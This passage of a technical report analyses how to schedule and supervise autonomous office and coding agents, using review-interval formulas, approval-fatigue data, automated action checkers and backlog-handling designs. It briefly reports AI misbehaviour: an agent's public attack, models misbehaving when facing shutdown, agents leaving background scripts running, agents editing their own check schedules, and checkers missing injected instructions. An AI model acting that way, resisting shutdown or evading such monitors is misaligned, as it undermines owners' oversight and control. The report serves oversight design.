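where K is the time needed per bit of information and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and focusing. The share of the observer's time that one instrument takes up is the number of looks per hour times D, in hours. If a check on one agent takes six minutes and the owner does it every two hours, that agent takes up 5% of the owner's time, and five such agents take up 25%.

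Most supervisors only want to know whether something has gone outside its limits and, as Senders and colleagues acknowledge, don't need to reconstruct a signal. A supervisor with this goal should look when the chance of a problem has grown large enough to justify looking, so the best time for the next look depends on the last reading. If the limit is 50 unhandled emails, an owner who finds 45 should check again sooner than one who finds five.

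Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculates how long a supervisor should wait between samples, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls each time using the best information available. The procedure relies on *preposterior analysis*, which estimates the value of information before obtaining it. The supervisor considers what a sample might reveal, what they would do in each case, and how much better the result would be than if they hadn't sampled. By this reasoning, even a thorough review has no value if it could not change any decision.

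People don't follow the best schedule very closely. When Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict the output of a randomly disturbed system, the participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were best. An owner who is nervous about a new agent may similarly check it more often than is useful.

### The cost of a review against the cost of waiting

To apply this to an agent, suppose faults occur at random, with an average of m per day. A fault might be a wrong address in the agent's notes, or a filter that sends a customer's emails to the wrong folder. Each fault does h dollars of harm a day until a person finds and fixes it, and each review costs c dollars. Let R be the number of days between reviews.

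On average, mR faults arrive between two reviews. Each has been there for R/2 days when the person finds it, so it has done hR/2 dollars of harm. The total harm per interval is mhR²/2, or mhR/2 per day. Adding the daily cost of reviews gives

cost per day = c/R + mhR/2

More frequent reviews raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal:

R* = √(2c / (mh))

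This formula has the same square-root form as the one for the best wake interval, but here the owner is balancing a person's time against undetected faults. If a review costs $5, a fault arrives every ten days on average (m = 0.1), and each does $100 of harm a day, the best interval between reviews is √(10/10), or one day.

| Review interval | Cost of reviews per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
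|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $20.00 | $1.25 | $21.25 |
| 1 day | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 days | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 1 week | $0.71 | $35.00 | $35.71 |

The owner doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since reviewing half or twice as often adds only 25% to the cost, but waiting a week is a serious mistake with these numbers.

The wake interval affects this result if each run has the same small chance of creating a fault, regardless of how many events it handles. Waking every 5 minutes instead of every 30 then makes m six times larger, and the best review interval falls from 24 hours to just under 10. Even with the review interval adjusted, the daily cost rises from $10 to about $24.

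The formula also assumes that every review finds every fault. If each review finds a given fault with probability d, the fault lasts R(1/d − 1/2) days on average, and the best interval becomes

R* = √(c / (mh(1/d − 1/2)))

With d = 0.5, the interval between reviews is about 14 hours, and the daily cost rises to about $17. Careless reviews therefore have to be more frequent, and they still leave the owner worse off than careful daily reviews.

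The daily fault rate, m, is the hardest number to estimate. An owner who has found no faults in 30 days can be 95% confident only that m is below about 0.1 (3 divided by the number of days), which still gives a check-in interval of one day. After a year without faults, the bound falls to about 0.008 and the interval rises to three and a half days. This assumes that the reviews would have caught any faults and that nobody changed the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions during the year.

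### Acts that nobody can undo

The formula works because stopping a fault early prevents most of its harm. If the agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong client, the whole loss L occurs at once, and a review an hour later recovers none of it. The daily cost becomes

c/R + mL

The second term no longer depends on R, so the total keeps falling as reviews become rarer, and the calculation gives no useful interval. A later review can still help prevent a repeat, but it can't protect the first victim. In the MJ Rathbun incident, for example, the agent's attack was public before its operator read it.

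A person has to approve such acts beforehand. Let p be the chance that the act is wrong, d the chance that the person notices, and a the cost of asking, including the delay. Approval is worthwhile when

d × p × L > a

If an agent's email has a 1% chance of being wrong, a mistake costs $500, and a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, asking for approval before sending saves $4.50 on average. The half minute the reviewer spends costs much less than that. But a request held for a daily review waits 12 hours on average, and if each hour of delay costs $1, the delay costs $12, which is more than the check saves. Approval requests therefore need to reach a person sooner than the next routine review.

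An agent may need approval for only a few of its actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so the share would be much higher for the office agent.

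### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met this problem when one operator had to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's *neglect tolerance*, or neglect time, as how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They call the work of each intervention the interaction effort. If both are in minutes, with N for neglect tolerance and I for interaction effort, the robot needs this share of the operator's attention:

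I / (I + N)

The inverse is the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = (I + N) / I

If an agent works acceptably for 55 minutes without attention and then needs five minutes of it, it takes up a twelfth of a person's time, so the fan-out is 12. Either doubling the neglect time to 110 minutes or halving the check-in to two and a half minutes raises the fan-out to 23.

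However, a person with 12 such agents would have no spare time. Senders and colleagues describe attention as a single server with a queue, so agents that need help at the same moment have to take turns. If the times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard model), each of the 12 agents waits about 11 minutes for the person. With seven agents, the wait is under four minutes.

Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to decide which needs attention, recalling what the chosen one was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Checking takes longer as the operator adds robots, and recalling takes longer as their situations become more varied. Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes after each check-in, and a check-in takes five minutes plus half a minute for every agent the person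 supervises. The fan-out is then about seven, compared with 12 if every check-in took only five minutes.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random spots and timed how long they kept going unaided. This overestimated how long operators left them alone, partly because operators saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and partly because they didn't trust the robots with small problems. Likewise, an owner may check an office agent every hour even if it can run unattended for a week.

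A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down makes it safe to ignore for longer, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Lengthening an agent's wake interval can likewise reduce the supervision it needs, partly because the agent does less.

There is little comparable evidence for language-model agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of parallel AI coding, measured the highest number of agents people ran at once and asked how many they felt comfortable supervising. Neither number is the same as fan-out, since a person can comfortably run ten agents while overlooking most of their mistakes.

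### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its study of early 2026, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

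Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections anyway. The agent did some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, although nobody established whether it asked at the right moments.

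This style of supervision requires somebody to be there. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were probably at or near the keyboard. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. An office agent that wakes at 3 a.m. has nobody to interrupt it or answer its questions until morning.

Anthropic's sample of tool calls included some from scheduled agents. One group of calls, for system health monitoring "during heartbeat checks", scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk on scales from 1 to 10. Another group, in which agents monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages, scored 7.5 and 1.7. Claude scored each call individually, so the low risk scores don't account for harm that builds up over several runs.

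Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was less common for complex tasks (67% of calls), where mistakes are probably harder to spot, than for the simplest ones (87%).

### When approval becomes a habit

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach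 rather than because they have spotted a danger.

Many users avoid the prompts. About 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users had used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

The test of 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Each worked in an artificial coding environment where the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

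The testers had less at stake than people working on their own code, so owners might do better, but the result still counts against asking about everything. If the office agent requested approval for each of its 288 events a day, its owner would receive more than 50 requests before the end of the first morning. Limiting approval to a few serious acts should help, but the 17% early in the session shows that people may not pay attention even when there are few prompts. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the approval in the email example saves 68 cents instead of $4.50.

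Anthropic has software do most of the approving. In *auto mode*, a separate model checks each risky action before allowing or blocking it. This model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

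Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. In an earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic advised against using it in place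 of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Some of the users Vorwerck interviewed distinguish reversible from irreversible acts, as in the formula. Zhou reviews each comment the agent writes on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. These are customer stories from Anthropic's own site, so they show what careful users do, not what is typical.

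Claude Code asks the user for approval if its automated checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When it runs without a user interface, as scheduled jobs often do, it ends the process instead. This is safer than continuing without approval, but the owner then needs an alert that the run stopped.

### Reports in batches

Between reviews, the agent's reports compete for attention with the other notifications on its owner's phone. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested how the timing of notifications affects people. After a week of normal use, 237 smartphone owners in India spent two weeks in one of four randomly assigned groups. One group received notifications as usual, one in hourly batches, one in three batches a day (9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), and one not at all. Everyone could still open an app to look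 for messages.

People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported paying better attention, feeling less stressed and getting more done than people who received them as usual. They unlocked their phones about 37 times a day on average, compared with 57 for those who received notifications as usual. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise hardly helped. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those who received them as usual, and no more attentive.

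For the office agent, this suggests a few summaries a day, even if the agent wakes every 30 minutes. An hourly report may be almost as disruptive as a continuous stream, and an agent that never reports could leave its owner worrying about what it is doing. But the people with three batches felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications, scoring 3.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.7, so an agent that reports in batches should still be able to send urgent alerts immediately.

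The trial is limited evidence about supervision. Nearly all outcomes were self-reported, Fitz and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and 31% of participants dropped out or completed too few surveys to count. The researchers also didn't measure whether people in any group missed something urgent or made worse decisions, so an owner who feels calmer with three summaries a day may or may not catch more of the agent's mistakes.

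### Are separate runs easier to pause and audit?

The documentation for Paperclip, a system that organizes agents like the staff of a company, argues that continuous agents have no natural stopping point and that it is hard to track what they did and when. It says an agent that works in separate heartbeats has clear start and end points, its owner can pause it before the next run, and every run leaves its own record. The documentation offers no measurements to support this, but parts of the argument are easy to test with arithmetic.

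The office agent works for six minutes in every 30, so a pause sent at a random moment has a four in five chance of arriving while it is asleep. The pause then takes effect at once, with no task half done. One time in five, the pause arrives during a run, and the agent handles three more events on average before it stops. If it woke every three hours, a pause would still arrive during a run one time in five, but the run would have 18 minutes left on average. The benefit depends on short runs, and it disappears as the load approaches 1 because the agent is then almost always working.

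An owner in a hurry can cancel a run instead. Paperclip sends a local process a request to stop, then kills it if it is still running after a grace period (15 seconds in the example settings). This may leave a task half finished. If the agent runs on another server, Paperclip by default only sends a request to start and counts the run as successful if the server accepts it. Paperclip then has no local process to kill, so the other server has to provide a way to stop the work.

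Pausing the timer may not stop other triggers from waking the agent. Paperclip lets outside events and other agents wake an agent, and its documentation mentions skipping paused agents only for scheduled wake-ups. An owner should test that a pause blocks the other kinds too. A pause also doesn't stop processes that an earlier run left running. For instance, the two background scripts that Shapira and colleagues' agent Ash started could have continued even if Ash never woke again.

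Continuous agents can also have stopping points. The surrounding software can refuse any tool request from the model, so it can pause the agent before its next action. This is a better way to stop a dangerous act than waiting for the run to end.

The case that scheduled runs are easier to audit is stronger. For each run, Paperclip records what triggered it, when it started and finished, how many tokens it used, its logs and the context the agent received. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the log, which can reveal later changes to the log if nobody has tampered with the fingerprint. A continuous agent could keep an equally detailed log, but somebody would have to decide where one piece of work ends and the next begins.

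A complete record of one run may not explain what the agent did. By default, Paperclip gives the agent very little context at the start and lets it fetch the rest, so the reviewer also needs to see what it fetched. If the agent acts on a false note from last Tuesday, its response may look sensible in today's run, and the reviewer would need last Tuesday's run to find the cause of the error.

Separate records also help only if somebody reads them. In Paperclip's example settings, an engineering agent wakes every three minutes, or 480 times a day. Reading the records of all those runs at half a minute each would take four hours. An owner could read a random tenth in 24 minutes and would probably notice a fault that affected many runs. If only one run went wrong, there would be a 90% chance that it wasn't in the sample.

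## Which scheduling designs reduce these risks, and at what cost?

To avoid acting on an outdated message, an agent can check for newer ones just before it acts, which probably adds less overhead than any other protection. After a long outage, reading the whole backlog before doing anything else should also help. Both steps take extra time and tokens, and no published test appears to have measured how much harm they prevent in a scheduled agent.

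### One backlog, three designs

Suppose the office computer is off from midnight to 08:00 and an event arrives every five minutes, so 96 are waiting when it restarts. In event 24, sent at 02:00, a sales manager travelling abroad asks the agent to email every customer a discount offer and handle the replies all week. In event 48, sent at 04:00, the IT department says it will switch the agent off at noon. In event 72, sent at 06:00, the manager cancels the offer. The following comparison of three ways to handle this backlog is based on reasoning, not measurements.

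If the agent replays the events in order, at a minute each, it emails the customers the offer at about 08:24. It reads about the switch-off at 08:48 and the cancellation at 09:12, 48 minutes after the customers received the offer. Between 08:48 and 09:12, the events it has read also suggest that it has a week-long assignment that the switch-off would cut short. The manager has already withdrawn the assignment, but the situation still resembles the conflicts that led models to misbehave in Anthropic's tests. Replay is simple and deals with the oldest events first, but it delays the agent's response to recent events, even urgent ones. For example, a 07:50 email about an 08:30 meeting is number 94, so the agent reads it at about 09:34.

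The software could instead start one coalesced run for the whole backlog. The 96 events total about 144,000 tokens, which fits in a large context window, so the agent could notice the cancellation before it sends anything. But coalescing doesn't control the order in which the agent reads and acts. If the mailbox tool returns 25 emails at a time, the agent may read the first page and send the offer before it opens the next. Even if it reads everything first, 47 other emails separate the instruction from its cancellation, and it may not connect them.

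In a two-pass run, the agent first reads all 96 events using tools that can't send, delete or change anything. It lists the requests in each event, which events cancel or replace earlier ones, and what is urgent. The software provides the other tools only after this pass, so the agent has a chance to find the cancellation before it can email any customers. If reading takes 15 seconds per event, a first pass that starts at 08:00 ends at 08:24, and the agent finds the email about the 08:30 meeting in time.

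The agent starts acting later under this design. If the remaining work takes 45 seconds per event, the agent finishes each event about 12 minutes later on average than under replay. Reading 144,000 tokens once costs about $1.15 at the rate used earlier, $8 per million tokens, and the agent has to reread some of the emails in the second pass. The list may also be wrong, since a model that would overlook the cancellation in one long run could overlook it here too, but the owner can inspect the list before the agent acts on it.

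### Waking for urgent events

Tests from 2026 measured the effects of adding event triggers, automated checks on tool calls, and human approval. Support for the other measures below comes from argument, or from experiments that tested something slightly different.

With event triggers, an agent can wake immediately for urgent events and handle the rest on a slow timer. Suppose two of the office agent's 12 events an hour are urgent, and the timer fires every three hours. The agent then runs 56 times a day, compared with 48 on the half-hour timer, and urgent events hardly wait. The other events wait about 105 minutes on average instead of 18.

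The timer also catches events that the trigger misses. In a simulated test by Hunt and colleagues, a model read free-text descriptions of what waiting agents were waiting for and decided which ones to wake. It woke none wrongly but missed 3.6% of the wake-ups. At that rate, the trigger would miss nearly two of the office agent's 48 urgent events a day, and the agent would not see them until the timer next fired. The coding-agent instructions in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* provide for a long "fallback heartbeat" when something else is the main trigger.

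*HiMe* (2026) compares triggers and timers directly, using a health agent that monitors data from wearable devices. Each model wrote its own trigger rules, such as a heart-rate threshold, and a cheap program checked them continuously. The researchers inserted 47 artificial anomalies into recorded data and compared the triggers with waking the same agent every five minutes:

| Model | Found with the timer | Found with triggers | Token use with the timer, relative to triggers |
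|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 29% | 121 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 89% | 76 times |
| Gemma-4-26B | 57% | 43% | 83 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 58% | 52% | 49 times |

Triggers saved a lot of computing, but the two larger models found fewer anomalies with them. The results also leave out anomalies for which no trigger fired. An office inbox is probably a harder case, because an urgent email is harder to define than a fast heartbeat.

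A trigger that interrupts a run in progress wastes money. CORAL, the research system built by Qu and colleagues, delivers its heartbeats by stopping the agent and restarting it with a new prompt. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that this wasted about 10% of CORAL's model calls, because the agent had usually already sent its next request and the provider charged for an answer that never arrived. The rival system in the paper, which puts such messages in the output of a tool the agent has just called, wasted no calls.

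Triggers also need a limit on how often they start runs. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives a limit of 30 event-triggered runs an hour and says ChatGPT may group several events together. Anthropic's cloud tasks drop GitHub events above an hourly cap. If 96 delayed notifications arrived at once, grouping could preserve them all, but dropping the excess would lose some unless the agent also checked the source on a slow timer.

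### Smaller batches, expiry dates and a last check

Limiting batch size keeps a backlog from filling the context window and makes the agent less likely to overlook one email among 95 others. But a limit of 24 would put the manager's instruction, the switch-off notice and the cancellation in three separate batches, and the agent would email the customers while processing the first, before reading the cancellation. Grouping emails by sender before splitting them into batches would keep the instruction and its cancellation together.

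A limit on the amount of text can also cut an event short. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a trigger that collects another program's output and truncates each batch at 16,384 bytes by default. That is roughly three of the office agent's emails, so such a trigger should pass on a reference to each email instead of its full text.

With an expiry date on each event, the software can set an old instruction aside before the agent acts on it. The right lifetime depends on how often people change their minds. If people change a certain kind of instruction at random, after 20 hours on average, the chance that it still stands after t hours is

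e^(−t/20)

This falls to 90% after about two hours and to 74% after six, which is the age of the manager's instruction at 08:00. With a two-hour limit, even an agent that replayed the events in order wouldn't send the offer. But the agent would also set aside a customer's order from 02:00 that still needs filling, so expired events should go to a person instead of being discarded. A cancellation shouldn't expire before the instruction it cancels.

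In Anthropic's desktop app, a task scheduled for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. if the computer has been asleep all day. Anthropic recommends that the owner write instructions telling the agent to skip the work after a certain hour.

Checking the current state just before acting would correct replay's main mistake and require one extra tool call. At 08:24, the agent would search for later messages from the manager and find the cancellation. Another change could still arrive between the check and the email, but with one minute between them and the same 20-hour average, the chance is about 0.08%. The mail software could remove this remaining risk by refusing to send if the manager had written again since the agent last checked.

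Paperclip can give the agent all its information at the start of a run instead of letting the agent fetch it. This saves calls, but according to Paperclip's documentation, the information may be out of date. Neither method prevents duplicate orders like those in the paper example.

### Separate sessions and outside limits

An isolated session costs less and keeps background reading out of the owner's conversation, but the agent cannot see instructions the owner gave only in chat. The isolation may also be incomplete. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, a scheduled job in its Hermes agent starts with no conversation history but still loads long-term memory, so a false claim saved there could enter the new session. In its August 2026 release, OpenClaw adopted a compromise in which recurring tasks created in a chat start as fresh runs with a small amount of recent conversation.

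Permissions are more reliable if software enforces them than if the model only reads them. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tested a check in which a separate model compares each tool call with the agent's original task and blocks calls that don't fit. Five models blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls caused by hidden instructions or poisoned documents. Calls from malicious add-ons were harder to detect. In a test of the complete system, the checks took about a second per call.

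The main drawback is that the check also blocks legitimate work. A combination of two models blocked about 92% of malicious calls and 1.9% to 6.7% of legitimate ones. If the office agent makes one checked call for each of its 288 daily events, that is about 5 to 19 legitimate calls blocked each day. Ge also calculates that if only 1% of calls were malicious, just 23% of the calls blocked by even the best locally run model would be malicious. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the checker. Such a check also wouldn't stop the discount offer, because the manager's instruction was to email customers.

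A person who had to approve the offer could stop it if they knew about the cancellation, so the approval request should show any later messages from the same manager. Approval adds delay, and people often check requests poorly, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed.

Products handle approval differently. ChatGPT pauses a scheduled task that needs approval until the user responds. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs scheduled tasks without asking for approval if the organization's policy allows it. A sandbox limits which files and networks Codex can use, and *Automations* warns that giving it full access raises the risk. Anthropic's cloud tasks normally run in auto mode, and the stored prompt can't count as approval for anything the agent does during the run.

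The sandbox or permission settings also have to cover the programs that wake the agent. By default, OpenClaw's trigger scripts run unattended with the agent's full permissions, including permission to execute commands. If an owner restricted only what the model can do after waking, these scripts would still be able to execute commands.

An agent that controls its schedule can check less often or create extra jobs. The standing instructions reproduced by Wilson and colleagues left OpenClaw agents "free to edit" their heartbeat checklist, which could once also contain the intervals. Nous Research removes the scheduling tools from Hermes's scheduled jobs, so one job can't create another. In Anthropic's desktop app, a task can change its own schedule only if the owner starts the run by hand and approves the change.

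The drawback of a fixed schedule is that the agent can't check less often when there is little to do. OpenClaw offers a compromise in which the agent proposes when to check next and the software keeps the wait within limits the owner has set, such as a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of four hours. With those limits, an agent that had just read the 04:00 switch-off notice could not stop its checks for a week or start running every minute.

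### What products do by default

Most of these products replace a series of missed wake-ups with at most one run, but they differ in when it starts. Anthropic's desktop app starts a catch-up run when the computer wakes, if the task missed a scheduled run in the past seven days. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes a similar rule for its coding agent. OpenClaw's *How automations work* says the software reschedules overdue agent jobs after a restart instead of running them immediately. An earlier version ran up to five missed jobs, five seconds apart, according to langcraft-flux, a third-party guide to OpenClaw's source code. Claude Code's /loop command, which repeats a prompt within a session, doesn't make up for runs missed while the session was closed.

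| Product | After missed wake-ups | If the agent is still busy | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's "Proactive check" | Reschedules the job after a restart | Waits | Owner's main conversation |
| Hermes heartbeat | Runs once | Waits | Current conversation |
| Hermes scheduled job | Runs once by default | Allows one claim per scheduled run | New session |
| Claude desktop task | Runs once | Skips the run | New session |
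| Claude Code /loop, fixed interval | Waits for the next scheduled time after a restart | Waits, then runs once | Current session |

The agent may not read the whole backlog in a single catch-up run. If it is told to check the last 30 minutes of email, the 08:00 run will cover only about six of the 96 events. The instructions should refer to everything the agent hasn't yet handled.

Overlapping runs are another risk, since two runs could answer the same email. According to Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, jobs that repeat at a set interval skip a run if the previous one is still going, but jobs on a cron schedule don't have this protection. Paperclip allows one run at a time and skips runs once the agent has used up its budget.

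A restart can interrupt a scheduled job after the agent has already changed something. OpenClaw normally retries the job once if it hadn't begun to deliver the result, and prompts the agent to work out what it has already done. This check resembles the first pass of the two-pass design, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't repeat an action. Hermes doesn't automatically repeat a scheduled run that has started. This avoids paying a bill twice, for example, but can leave work half done.

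OpenClaw doesn't impose quiet hours by default. An owner can restrict each job to certain hours, but this leaves a larger backlog in the morning. A custom schedule in Claude's desktop app can have the same effect.

Scheduling designs also differ in whether a paused agent runs missed work when its owner resumes it. In Nous Research's Hermes, resuming a heartbeat restarts its interval, so no old wake-up fires immediately. But if a regular scheduled job came due during the pause, Hermes may run the job as soon as the owner resumes it, which could surprise an owner who paused the agent because it was misbehaving. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks by itself, which limits forgotten jobs but could also stop one the owner still relies on.

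Several products stagger start times so that many agents don't call a model provider at once. OpenClaw spreads jobs scheduled on the hour over up to five minutes. Most recurring /loop tasks start late by up to half their interval, capped at 30 minutes. For an evenly spaced task, the delay is the same every time, so the office agent's wake-ups would still be 30 minutes apart and events wouldn't wait longer on average. The delay matters more for work tied to a set time, such as a 09:00 report.

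A run's reported status doesn't reliably show whether the agent did its job. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so it can appear even when the agent couldn't complete the work. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 real tasks that agents had delegated. Three had failed, and the system had recorded all three as done.

### How the designs compare

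The last table applies these arguments to the office agent. The times come from the examples above, and the other entries are judgements, not test results.

| Design | Delay | Risk of stale action | Handling of conflicts | Visibility to the owner | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour timer | 18 minutes on average | Moderate | Can connect events from the same half hour | Regular runs, if the owner reads the records | 48 runs a day |
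| Replay after an outage | About 96 minutes for the newest event in the backlog | High without a last check | May find a cancellation after acting | Clear order of actions, but no overall plan | Low if one session handles all events, higher with a run for each |
| One coalesced run | Similar to replay | Lower if the agent reads everything first | Can connect all events but may overlook some | One long record to review | Loads the session once |
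| Two-pass run | First action after 24 minutes | Low with a last check | Best chance of finding a cancellation before acting | The owner can inspect the plan first | Extra reading and planning |
| Urgent triggers with a three-hour timer | Almost none for urgent events, 105 minutes on average for others | Low for urgent events, higher for others | May split related events between runs | Irregular runs, so the record should show what started each | 56 runs a day plus a small monitoring program |
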